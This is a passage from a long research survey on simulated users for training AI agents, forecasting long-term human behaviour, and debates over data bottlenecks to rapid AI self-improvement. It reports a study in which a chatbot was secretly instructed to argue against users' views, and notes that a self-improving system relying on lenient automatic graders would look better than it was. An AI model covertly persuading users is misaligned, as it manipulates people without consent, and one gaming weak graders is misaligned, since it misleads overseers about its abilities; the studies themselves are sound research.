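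The team also asked 111 people to write their own reply to a Reddit post and then rate how similar three simulated replies were to it. HumanLM's reply was the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with about a third by chance. Training on real replies helps, but predicting what a particular person will say is still very hard.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

An agent may not need exact predictions as long as its simulated customers behave like customers in general. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this on the 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They recruited 451 people to play the customer, collected three conversations per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

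The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. The simulated customers were easier to serve. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its messages, while people did so in 15.3% of theirs. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished the same task in three turns.

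Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. For each type of behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 min(m, h) / (m + h)

where m is the simulator's rate and h the human rate. GPT-4o's politeness scores 47.6, for example. The index averages four areas of behaviour with two other scores, one for how closely the agent's success rate matches the human one and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7.

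Stronger models were not always more faithful. Newer GPT models generally did better, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7. One likely reason is that developers train these models to be helpful assistants, which makes them more patient and thorough than customers often are.

The human data in this comparison has weaknesses too. The participants all lived in the United States and were acting out someone else's problem. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check as successful. The check is sometimes too strict, but a person with no real order at stake may also miss a wrong refund.

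For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited eight groups of about 40 people and one of 22 across the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing the simulator can therefore look like an improvement of about nine points in the agent.

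With American participants, the agent's success rate across the 18 tasks was 45.2%. Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers, and found that its success rate with people differed from its rate with simulated customers by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

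Some of this gap probably comes from choosing tasks based on difficulty measured in only five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. Such a task would look better in any new set of runs, even with the same simulator. A second set of simulated runs would have separated this effect from real differences between people and models.

The comparison between groups of people avoids this problem. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A developer who tests an agent with only one standard simulated customer would miss the gap between dialects.

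### The mix of users

A simulator can also match people's average behavior but miss how they differ from one another. If 15% of customers are always polite and the rest never are, a simulator that makes every customer polite 15% of the time gets the average right, but none of its customers behaves like a real one.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the whole distributions of real and simulated user behavior. They took 5,000 logged WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, had a model extract each user's goal, and gave the goals to 24 simulators. Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. A clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 groups.

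The study used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and simulated users were distributed across the groups. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. If 70% of real users were terse but only 10% of simulated ones were, the divergence would be about 0.21.

Two matched sets of real users scored 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best simulator on coding, at 0.246, and scored 0.466 on writing. Only UserLM-8b did better on writing, at 0.411, but it was trained on WildChat and so may have seen the test conversations. Gemini produced too few terse, businesslike messages and too many greetings and thanks. Larger models weren't always more realistic here either, since a Llama model with eight billion parameters did better than one with 70 billion.

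These scores may exaggerate the gap. The real users had talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model, and people correct a weak assistant more often than a strong one. Still, the difference in assistants is unlikely to explain all the extra greetings.

Many of the simulators also behaved alike, especially those from the same family, so an agent's success with five of them is much weaker evidence than success with five different kinds of people. Mixing simulators helps a little. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the coding score fell from 0.246 to 0.226, which closes about 9% of the gap to the real-user level.

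### Training simulators on human conversations

Seven simulators appear in both Zhou and colleagues' test and Mehri and colleagues'. The last two in the table learned from human data.

| Simulator | Index on τ-bench (higher is better) | Divergence, coding (lower is better) | Divergence, writing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.6 | 0.469 | 0.615 |
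| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 0.334 | 0.533 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| UserLM-8b | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 |

HumanLM-opinion, which learned from Reddit comments, has the lowest index on τ-bench but almost the best score on coding. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised simulators struggle to follow detailed role-play instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Mehri and colleagues gave the simulators only a general goal, which is easier to follow. A small model can apparently learn how people behave in a chat and still be unable to play a customer with two orders and a refund limit. A simulator's good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

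Newer methods combine human conversations with other training. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a simulator by rewarding replies that are hard to tell from the real user's, a reward that depends less on exact content than BERTScore does. A judging model rated its replies as more human-like than those from a simulator trained for similarity to the real replies.

*MIMESIS* (2026) comes closer to showing that a better simulator produces a better agent. Its nine-billion-parameter simulator was trained on human conversations and then through reinforcement learning with 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. This shows that the agents' skills carry over to other simulators, but people may differ from all of them.

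A simulator can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulators assess each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. In a test that also had no human users, small assistants trained on these assessments satisfied more items on a checklist than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores, and they took less compute to train.

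### Copying the habits of logged users

A developer can also have a model imitate a real person's habits without changing the model itself. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 7,275 profiles from WildChat users. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, with examples from that user's messages to show the model how far to take each habit. For instance, an instruction to repeat words for emphasis comes with the example "the most the most famous food".

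In a test on 600 conversations, a judging model compared each simulated user with the real one in five respects. The researchers had first removed any examples taken from the test conversation. The profiles raised the overall match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for manner, writing style, information-sharing and pacing rose from about 7% to 33%, a large improvement that still left about two-thirds of those comparisons failing.

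Hand-written descriptions are less reliable. Given a description of an extremely distraught customer, Llama 3 wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was upset. In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice the human rate. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

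On τ-bench, the WildChat profiles lowered the agent's success rate by about three points on average, but the effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on the simulator and the type of task. A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. In one failure, a terse profile led the simulated customer to leave out which reservations to cancel, and the agent cancelled four instead of two. A terse real customer is more likely to mention the detail that matters most to them.

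### Reacting to an unhelpful assistant

The agent changes during training, so a simulator has to react sensibly to behaviour that its human data never included. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi and colleagues collected 4,146 shopping conversations from 897 paid participants. They sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately unhelpful assistant, which misread keywords, wandered off the subject and used a degraded search. Participants then reviewed each conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

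The team built three simulators on Gemini models. The first used only a prompt, the second also saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was a fine-tuned model. The last two drew only on conversations with the good assistant and were then tested with the bad one. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report, in a blog post also called *ConvApparel*, that the prompt-only simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

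None of the three passed for human. A classifier trained on both kinds of conversation told them apart with 99% accuracy, and even one that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 92%. But not every difference matters for training. Flawless grammar gives a simulator away but probably does the agent little harm, whereas endless patience could teach the agent to waste the customer's time. Meshi and Goldman say nobody yet knows how much realism an agent needs.

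*ConvApparel* also casts doubt on using a judge's ratings of user satisfaction as a reward. A judging model's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.165 with the users' own, and human observers did no better, at 0.155, apparently because much of what users feel doesn't show in the text.

Logged data can cause a subtler error. Developers often have a model read a whole conversation, label the user, for example as "easily frustrated", and give that label to the simulator, but the agent in that conversation may have caused the frustration. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two products. Customers buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations end in a purchase. A new agent that always recommends the first product would sell it 80%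 of the time, but a simulator that assigns the label "buys" to half of its customers in advance would still show a purchase rate of 50%.

Their solution is to have the simulator work out the user's state at each turn from the conversation so far, and to tell it what kind of agent it is talking to. They tested this with assistants that were not used in the simulator's training. When the assistant was very terse, people wrote 11.7 words per message. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, the turn-by-turn version 14.1, and the version with both changes 11.8. The turn-by-turn change is more useful for reinforcement learning, because the agent's behaviour shifts throughout training while any written description of it stays the same.

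### A validation routine

Before training against a simulator, a developer can test it with a modest number of human conversations.

1. Record people using the current agent on the intended tasks, with their own problems where possible. Include easy and hard tasks, and the main groups of expected users. Use some people's conversations to build the simulator and keep other people's for testing.
2. Compare two random halves of the human test conversations with each other. The difference between them is the best score that a simulator can reasonably achieve.
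3. Run the simulator on the same tasks with the same agent. Compare message length, how much the first message reveals, politeness, complaints and how often users give up. Look at the spread as well as the average, and read some conversations.
4. Replace the agent with a deliberately unhelpful one, for both people and the simulator. The simulated users should become annoyed, and leave, about as often as the real ones.
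5. Compare the agent's success rates by difficulty and by group of users, using separate runs to decide which tasks are hard. With 200 human and 200 simulated conversations, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of five points. That is enough to detect a gap of 14 points, like the one between 63.6% and 77.8% in Zhou and colleagues' test, but detecting a gap of three points would take about 2,200 of each.
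6. Repeat the test with simulators from different model families. If the ranking of two agents changes with the simulator, only people can settle which is better.
7. During training, regularly have new people try the agent. If its success rate rises with simulated users but not with people, it is adapting to the simulator's habits, and the developer should correct the simulator before training any further.

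## Modelling how people behave over months and years

A developer can test a simulated customer within days, because real customers finish their conversations in minutes. But some of the most important questions about an assistant concern its long-term effects. An AI tutor might give a hint as soon as a pupil gets stuck, or let the pupil struggle for a few minutes first, and a school would want to know which approach leaves pupils better at mathematics a year later. The company behind the spreadsheet assistant might ask whether, after six months, users check their own formulas more carefully or have stopped checking them.

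These examples involve two tasks, forecasting outcomes and estimating effects. Forecasting means estimating P(Yₜ₊ₖ | Hₜ), the probability of an outcome Y after k more weeks, given a person's history H up to week t. Estimating an effect means comparing the average outcome if every pupil had the hinting tutor with the average if every pupil had the waiting one. A model that forecasts well can still be wrong about effects. If a school gives the hinting tutor mainly to struggling pupils, its records will show low marks after hints. A model trained on those records will correctly forecast low marks for such pupils, even though their marks might have been lower without the hints.

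### Why expanding seeds stops helping

A model can turn one tutoring log into a thousand invented pupils, each with an exam result a year later, but no program can check those results the way Excel can check a total. A second model is a poor check because it may share the first one's errors. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 16 models estimated the results of opinion surveys. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

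Real outcomes could replace the missing program, but they arrive slowly. Cursor produces a new version of its model every five hours. If it had to wait a year for each user's reaction, the reaction would be to a model about 1,750 versions old.

Logs also leave out people who stopped using the product. Suppose that 1,000 pupils start with a demanding tutor and 1,000 with a gentler one. The demanding tutor keeps 600 pupils, who gain 10 points on average, and the gentler one keeps 900, who gain 8. Pupils who leave gain 2 points with either tutor. The demanding tutor looks better in the logs, by 10 points to 8, but across everyone who started, the gentler one did better, by 7.4 points to 6.8. Generating more data from the logs would repeat the mistake. Like logged conversations, these logs also contain no reactions to anything the tutors never did, such as making a pupil wait for a hint.

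People also adapt to the system. A pupil who discovers that a hint appears after a minute may stop trying and wait for it, so a simulator built from first-week sessions can be wrong about the tenth week. Conditions outside the system also change, sometimes suddenly. Homework records from 2021, for example, describe pupils who did not yet have ChatGPT. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* that ten months accounted for 41% of the squared month-to-month variation in US consumer confidence from 2014 to 2026. A simulator trained only on quiet months would have missed most of the large changes.

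### Small weekly errors and short recordings

Suppose a simulator gets a person's week right 98% of the time. This is a generous assumption, because simulated customers are too cooperative even within a single conversation. If errors are independent and the simulation never recovers from one, the chance of a fully correct year is 0.98⁵², or about 35%, and the chance of five correct years is about 0.5%. A 90% chance of a correct year would require 99.8% accuracy each week.

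Both assumptions are simplifications. Timetables and habits often pull people back to their usual course. If a simulation that has gone wrong has a 20% chance of recovering each week, it will be right in the final week about 91% of the time, although the chance of a year without errors is still 35%. An accuracy of 91% in the final week may be good enough to predict an exam result. But some errors are permanent, such as when a simulated pupil drops mathematics in week ten and the real one continues. Errors also tend to repeat, because a simulator that overestimates a pupil's patience will probably do so every week.

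The second calculation concerns the length of recordings. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data will slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it. In it, Tom Davidson proposes teaching AI systems a job by having a thousand people record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That gives 1,000 × 4/12, or about 333 person-years, which Davidson rounds to 300.

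Four-month recordings could work well for jobs made up of tasks that take hours or weeks, because they would contain many finished tasks. But the longest delay they could show between an action and its result is four months, and only for actions on the first day, so they would contain no five-year histories. Recording 67 people for five years would produce 67 such histories and about the same number of person-years, but it would take five years. For slow effects, a developer should therefore count how many people a dataset follows for the whole delay, as well as its total hours.

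### Simulating people from interviews and surveys

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised in 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each person and had it predict answers it had not been shown.

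| Method | Accuracy on the GSS (%) |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3 |
| Demographic description | 60.4 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2 |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

The last row is a practical ceiling, because people do not always repeat their own answers. The interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds of the gap between always choosing the most common answer and that ceiling. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is relative to people's own consistency over two weeks. On that scale, always choosing the most common answer would score about 75%.

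The simulations reproduced people's views at about the time of the interview. The two-week gap was between the participants' own two sets of answers, so the study does not test whether a simulation can follow someone over a longer period. The method also worked better for opinions than for behaviour. In economic games played for real money, the average error was 0.29 for simulations based on interviews and survey answers and 0.27 for those based on demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games themselves. This is a serious weakness for modelling a tutor's effects, which depend largely on what pupils do.

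Binz and colleagues aimed more directly at behaviour with Centaur, a language model they fine-tuned on records of individual choices in psychology experiments. They claim that it can "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that this claim has drawn criticism of their methods. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that a model trained on such records can predict the choices of participants outside its training data. But a laboratory session usually lasts an hour or two, so the records contain little about how habits form over a year.

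Twin-2K-500 is a dataset of about 2,000 people who each answered some 500 questions. Researchers can use it to build digital twins, which are models prompted to answer as one particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with the people they represent and describes five systematic distortions. Its studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to an analysis before seeing the results. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, also reported that twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent. These studies test whether a twin can answer new questions as its person would, but not whether its answers would change when that person's views do.

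### Tests on panels

Panel surveys collect answers from the same people repeatedly, so they can show how people change. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas for 500 people in the LISS panel of Dutch households, using their answers from before 2023. They then had models predict the same people's answers to other questions in 2023. The best persona matched 53.6% of answers exactly, compared with 47.8% for a model given no information about the person. The best model given only background facts, such as age and income, matched 51.5%, so years of earlier answers added about two percentage points.

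Repeating each person's previous answer to the same question would be a harder baseline to beat, since many opinions hardly change. The personas did best on questions that most people answer alike. Lewis and Sauro similarly conclude in *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users* that simulated users are most promising where the answers are already known and stable.

Lin and colleagues measured how stable people's survey answers are when they tested their own system, ConsumerSim. The system starts each simulated household from a person's circumstances and first survey answers, and revises an answer only when new public information seems important to that household. The researchers surveyed American adults about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. Depending on the question, 68% to 85% of participants gave the same answer after four weeks.

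ConsumerSim predicted well how the gaps between groups, such as people with and without shares, would change over eight weeks. The correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.93, or 0.77 without the comparisons between political parties. The lower figure is more informative because the Democrats won control of Congress during the study, which made it easy to guess that the parties' supporters would move apart. ConsumerSim also received the news as it came out, so it predicted people's reactions to the election but not the result.

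The predictions were much less accurate for individuals than for the group average. After adjustment for each person's starting point, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.089, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation. A regression trained on the actual changes reached only 0.034 with the same information, and 0.168 when the researchers added psychological and financial traits. Individual differences largely cancel out in a group average, so a developer can predict the average accurately while knowing little about how any one user will change.

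*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) covers much longer periods. The researchers fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German panel that has run for decades. Each history is a dated list of events, such as starting an apprenticeship, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. The researchers cut each history at a random point and had the model predict what came next. It predicted the right event 61.6% of the time, only slightly more often than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, at 58.2%. Its advantage was much larger on timing. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost.

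This is good evidence that a language model can learn long-run patterns from enough human records. Some of those patterns are easy to learn; for example, the end of military service almost always follows its start. The model's predicted dates for particular future events were off by 4.2 years on average. The events it predicts are also much coarser than study habits or how carefully someone checks a spreadsheet. Because the test cuts off people's histories at points throughout the records, it does not show how well the model would forecast a period unlike those it learned from.

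Recent human data can still be more valuable than a strong model. Bang and colleagues express the accuracy of any estimate as the number of random respondents who would give an equally accurate one:

r = V / G

An estimate is worth V/G respondents, where V is the variance of a single person's answer and G is the estimate's mean squared error. If opinion is split 60 to 40, V is 0.48, so an estimate with a mean squared error of 0.0048 is worth 100 respondents. For 44 American poll questions repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was worth 286 respondents as an estimate of the later one. Models' estimates were worth 18 to 86 respondents without the earlier result, and the best model's estimates were worth 390 when its prompt included it.

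### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, the study randomly assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation.

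Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), equivalent to one percentage point on a question with two answers. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for all groups, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The covert version also made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, by 0.11 standard deviations. A simulator that modelled only political opinions would not have shown this side effect.

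To predict this result, a simulator would have needed to estimate both how many people would hear the argument and how much it would persuade them. A prediction based on the single openly persuasive conversation, assuming everyone would hear the argument, would have been 0.36, about ten times the actual effect. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Using that figure would have lowered the prediction to 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18, which is still more than five times too high.

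Participants' old chat logs helped predict how many persuasive conversations they would have, but not how much their opinions would change. Velez and colleagues reran participants' earlier conversations with the secret instructions added and counted how often the chatbot would have raised the topic. The third of participants with the highest counts later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their opinions did not change any more than the other group's.

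Models can predict the results of experiments to some extent. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, with worse performance on complex social issues. Some of those results may have been in the model's training text. Predicting that persuasion would have some effect would also have been little use here, because the question was whether it would move opinion by one point or twenty. Simulations tend to exaggerate the size of experimental effects, and Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys removed only 46% of that exaggeration.

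Some people anticipated a weak effect without using a simulator. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warned that influencing people in the real world might be harder than persuading them in studies. A week before the results appeared, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that persuasion had not carried over from studies to real life. A simulator might also have predicted a weak effect, but without the experiment a developer would have had no good reason to trust its estimate of the effect's size.

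### Forecasting tasks from dated records

Developers can now use the experiment to test any simulator that has had no access to the result. More generally, they can use old records to build tasks with known outcomes.

1. Choose a record with reliable dates, such as several years of schoolwork and exam results.
2. Pick a cut-off date and hide everything after it, including later corrections to earlier entries.
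3. Have a generator write questions that the hidden part answers, such as whether a pupil will pass algebra by the following June.
4. Give the solver the earlier part and ask for a probability, p.
5. Reward it with 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

This formula encourages honest probabilities. If a pupil has a 70% chance of passing, an answer of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while an answer of 1 scores 0.70.

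With recorded life histories, developers can check a model's answers without waiting for new outcomes, so it becomes useful again to expand each record into many tasks. Liu and colleagues turned the life histories for LifeSentence into 18 kinds of task, including predicting events, filling gaps and putting shuffled events in order. But a thousand questions about one pupil still depend on one life, and pupils at the same school are not fully independent examples because they share teachers and exams. Developers should therefore split training and test data by person and by period.

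The outcome to be predicted must not be in the solver's training data. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the best model was equivalent to 345 respondents on 21 GSS questions but to only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes, which suggests that it had memorised some GSS results. Removing dates may not help, because the language model in ConsumerSim could often identify the period from undated information. Outcomes from after the model's training are safer, but there are fewer of them, and they may be in later models' training data.

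These tasks teach forecasting, but ordinary records do not show what would have happened with a different tutor. Old randomised trials are better for learning about effects. The solver receives the trial's design and starting data and must predict the measured difference between the groups. Each trial provides only a few such answers, however many questions a generator writes about it.

### Short-term proxies

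A proxy is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, such as next week's quiz for next year's exam. It can fail even if pupils who do well in quizzes nearly always do well in exams. Suppose the hinting tutor raises quiz marks by eight points and exam marks by one, while the waiting tutor raises quiz marks by three and exam marks by five. A developer who trains for quiz marks will choose the hinting tutor, although the waiting tutor raises exam marks more.

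To test a proxy, the developer needs several past experiments that measured both quiz and exam scores. If the changes that raised quiz scores most also raised exam scores most, the developer can use quizzes to judge similar changes after a week instead of a year. Quiz scores might not predict exam scores for a new kind of tutor, so the developer should still check some exam results later.

Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect on opinions was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of it remained. Multiplying other immediate effects by 0.6 to estimate later ones would be risky, because this result covers only one topic over one short period.

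Attitudes can also be poor proxies for actions. Lin and colleagues found that the official US consumer confidence index barely improved forecasts of the next month's housing activity, vehicle sales and spending on durable goods once the forecasts included standard economic data.

### Long-running panels

Someone eventually has to follow real people over time to learn how they behave with a new kind of assistant. Participants should agree in advance to repeated measurements and to the use of their data in training, and they should be free to withdraw. A long-term study of an AI tutor, for example, would randomly assign pupils to tutoring styles, including ones the current tutor never uses, and would test pupils who stop using the tutor as well as those who continue.

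Such a panel has to be large. For an effect of d standard deviations, the number of pupils needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect of 0.1, n is 1,570. If a fifth of the pupils cannot be tested a year later, each group has to start with nearly 2,000. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 81% of the assigned participants completed the final survey. Losses can be much greater, as only 52% of those in Lin and colleagues' first survey gave complete answers in all three surveys.

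A developer can avoid waiting a full year for every result by enrolling a new group each month. After the first year, one-year results arrive monthly, although each describes the tutor as it was a year earlier. Models can also help developers get more from the data. When Bang and colleagues gave their best model a poll's overall result, its estimates for subgroups were on average as informative as responses from 163 people in each subgroup, compared with 27 when the model didn't have the overall result.

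### What is slow and what is impossible

More computing power can help to analyse data from a panel study, but researchers still have to wait a year to see how a pupil changes over that time. Waiting will provide only part of the missing knowledge, and the rest will never be available.

| What the developer wants to know | Can it be learned? |
|---|---|
| The average effect of a tutoring style after one year | Yes, with a year-long randomised trial |
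| The average five-year effect of a tutor released today | Yes, but only forecasts are possible for the next five years |
| What happened to pupils who left | Only if someone can still contact them or find their records |
| The effect of a style that nobody has tried | Forecasts are possible, but measuring it requires a trial |
| What one pupil would have achieved over the same year with the other tutor | No, because the pupil lives through the year only once |
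| Every event in one person's coming year | No, because some depend on chance and on other people |

A school choosing between two tutors needs to know the average effect on pupils like its own, not the last two items. A trial can measure that effect in a year.

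## How long human experts will remain the limit

A year-long trial can't be shortened, but most tasks produce results much sooner, and many of these are limited by experts' time. A developer has to decide how much of that time to buy now. Tasks that experts build today may lose their value within months if better generators arrive soon. But if those generators take longer, a developer who waits will have a model that is weak in the fields where experts are hardest to replace.

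Most published arguments about how long human experts will remain the limit are part of a larger debate about whether AI systems could soon improve themselves very quickly. Both sides have had to explain what human data is for and when it might stop mattering, so their reasoning is useful here too.

### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson, whose Forethought essay of September 2026 proposed recording a thousand people at work, distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A quantity shortage means a developer needs more data of a kind it already has. A quality shortage means it needs data that teaches the same skills at a higher level. A coverage shortage means its data lacks a skill or a piece of knowledge altogether. For example, a collection of finished financial models doesn't show the steps an analyst took to build them.

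A generator can increase the quantity of data for the spreadsheet assistant by planting more errors in more workbooks, and a specialist can raise the data's quality by contributing subtler errors. To cover the company's unwritten rule about refunds, the developer has to learn it from someone who knows it.

Davidson's argument then runs as follows.

1. AI systems become as good as people at AI research. He thinks data shortages could significantly delay this stage. Code is plentiful, but there is much less data that demonstrates good research judgement. If reinforcement learning generalises poorly, developers may have to build data for many parts of the work separately.
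2. These systems improve AI software faster and faster, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. Quantity is no obstacle here, because better software means getting the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.
3. Quality becomes harder to raise. Developers currently extract it from experts and from things that experts built. Beyond the level of the best people, AI has to construct better material itself. Davidson thinks it can, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and a model can also spend a long time working out a demonstration.
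4. Coverage gets worse. Models understand the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. A technique that an AI has just invented has no such literature, and a few papers won't teach it to systems that learn as inefficiently as current ones. AI can write the missing literature, but at a cost that Davidson calls a paradigm tax.
5. AI develops methods that learn from as few examples as people do, and uses them to learn ordinary jobs from a modest amount of real data.

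He concludes that data shortages will slow the explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. He reasons that the shortages will delay every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still speeds up.

That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled each time, multiplying the three periods by 1.5, 3 and 6, every step would take 18 months and progress would not speed up. Davidson has a reason to expect a constant handicap, since every new technique starts with no published research on it, but he has no measurements. He also points out that data in many areas is already close to the human ceiling. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

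The first step matters most to someone buying expert time today, and Davidson is much less confident that data will be no obstacle in that step. He also expects experts to keep contributing until fairly late in the second step. So even a fairly optimistic argument about self-improving AI gives a developer little reason to stop hiring experts now.

### From digital tasks to real work

The fifth step is the most disputed. Davidson separates a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method worked for both. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also worked for images, sound and robot control. He therefore proposes that AI develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding, and test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software, along with a few real tasks. The AI would revise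 the method until it transferred well.

His examples support a narrower claim, that a good method can learn a new field once it has data and feedback from that field. AlphaZero could practise Go because a program could apply the rules and determine the winner. Robotics seems to be following the same pattern. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot training to develop as language model training did, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulation. But those simulations would start from real data, and he says the remaining research is to make reinforcement learning work this way.

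Driving is a harder case for Davidson. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares a teenager, who needs about 20 hours of practice, with Waymo's cars, which needed vastly more. The comparison shows that far more efficient learning is possible. However, self-driving cars have also taken decades because safety limits how quickly developers can test each version on the road, and a better learning method wouldn't remove that limit.

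Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, objects that efficiency can't make up for data that doesn't exist. A learner a thousand times as efficient needs one example instead of a thousand, but it still needs that one. For most work, Reed argues, the internet contains descriptions of the work and advice about it, but no record of anyone doing it. Code is an exception because the text is itself the work. He compares learning other kinds of work from the internet to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

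Reed also doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could tell which of two learning methods was better without testing them on real problems. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders had accepted on one benchmark. A system that used such graders to improve itself would appear better than it was.

Davidson's plan allows for some real tests, which answers much of this objection when a test takes a day but far less of it when a test takes a year. The disagreement is therefore about how many real tests a new learning method needs and how long each one takes, and both will differ from one kind of work to another.

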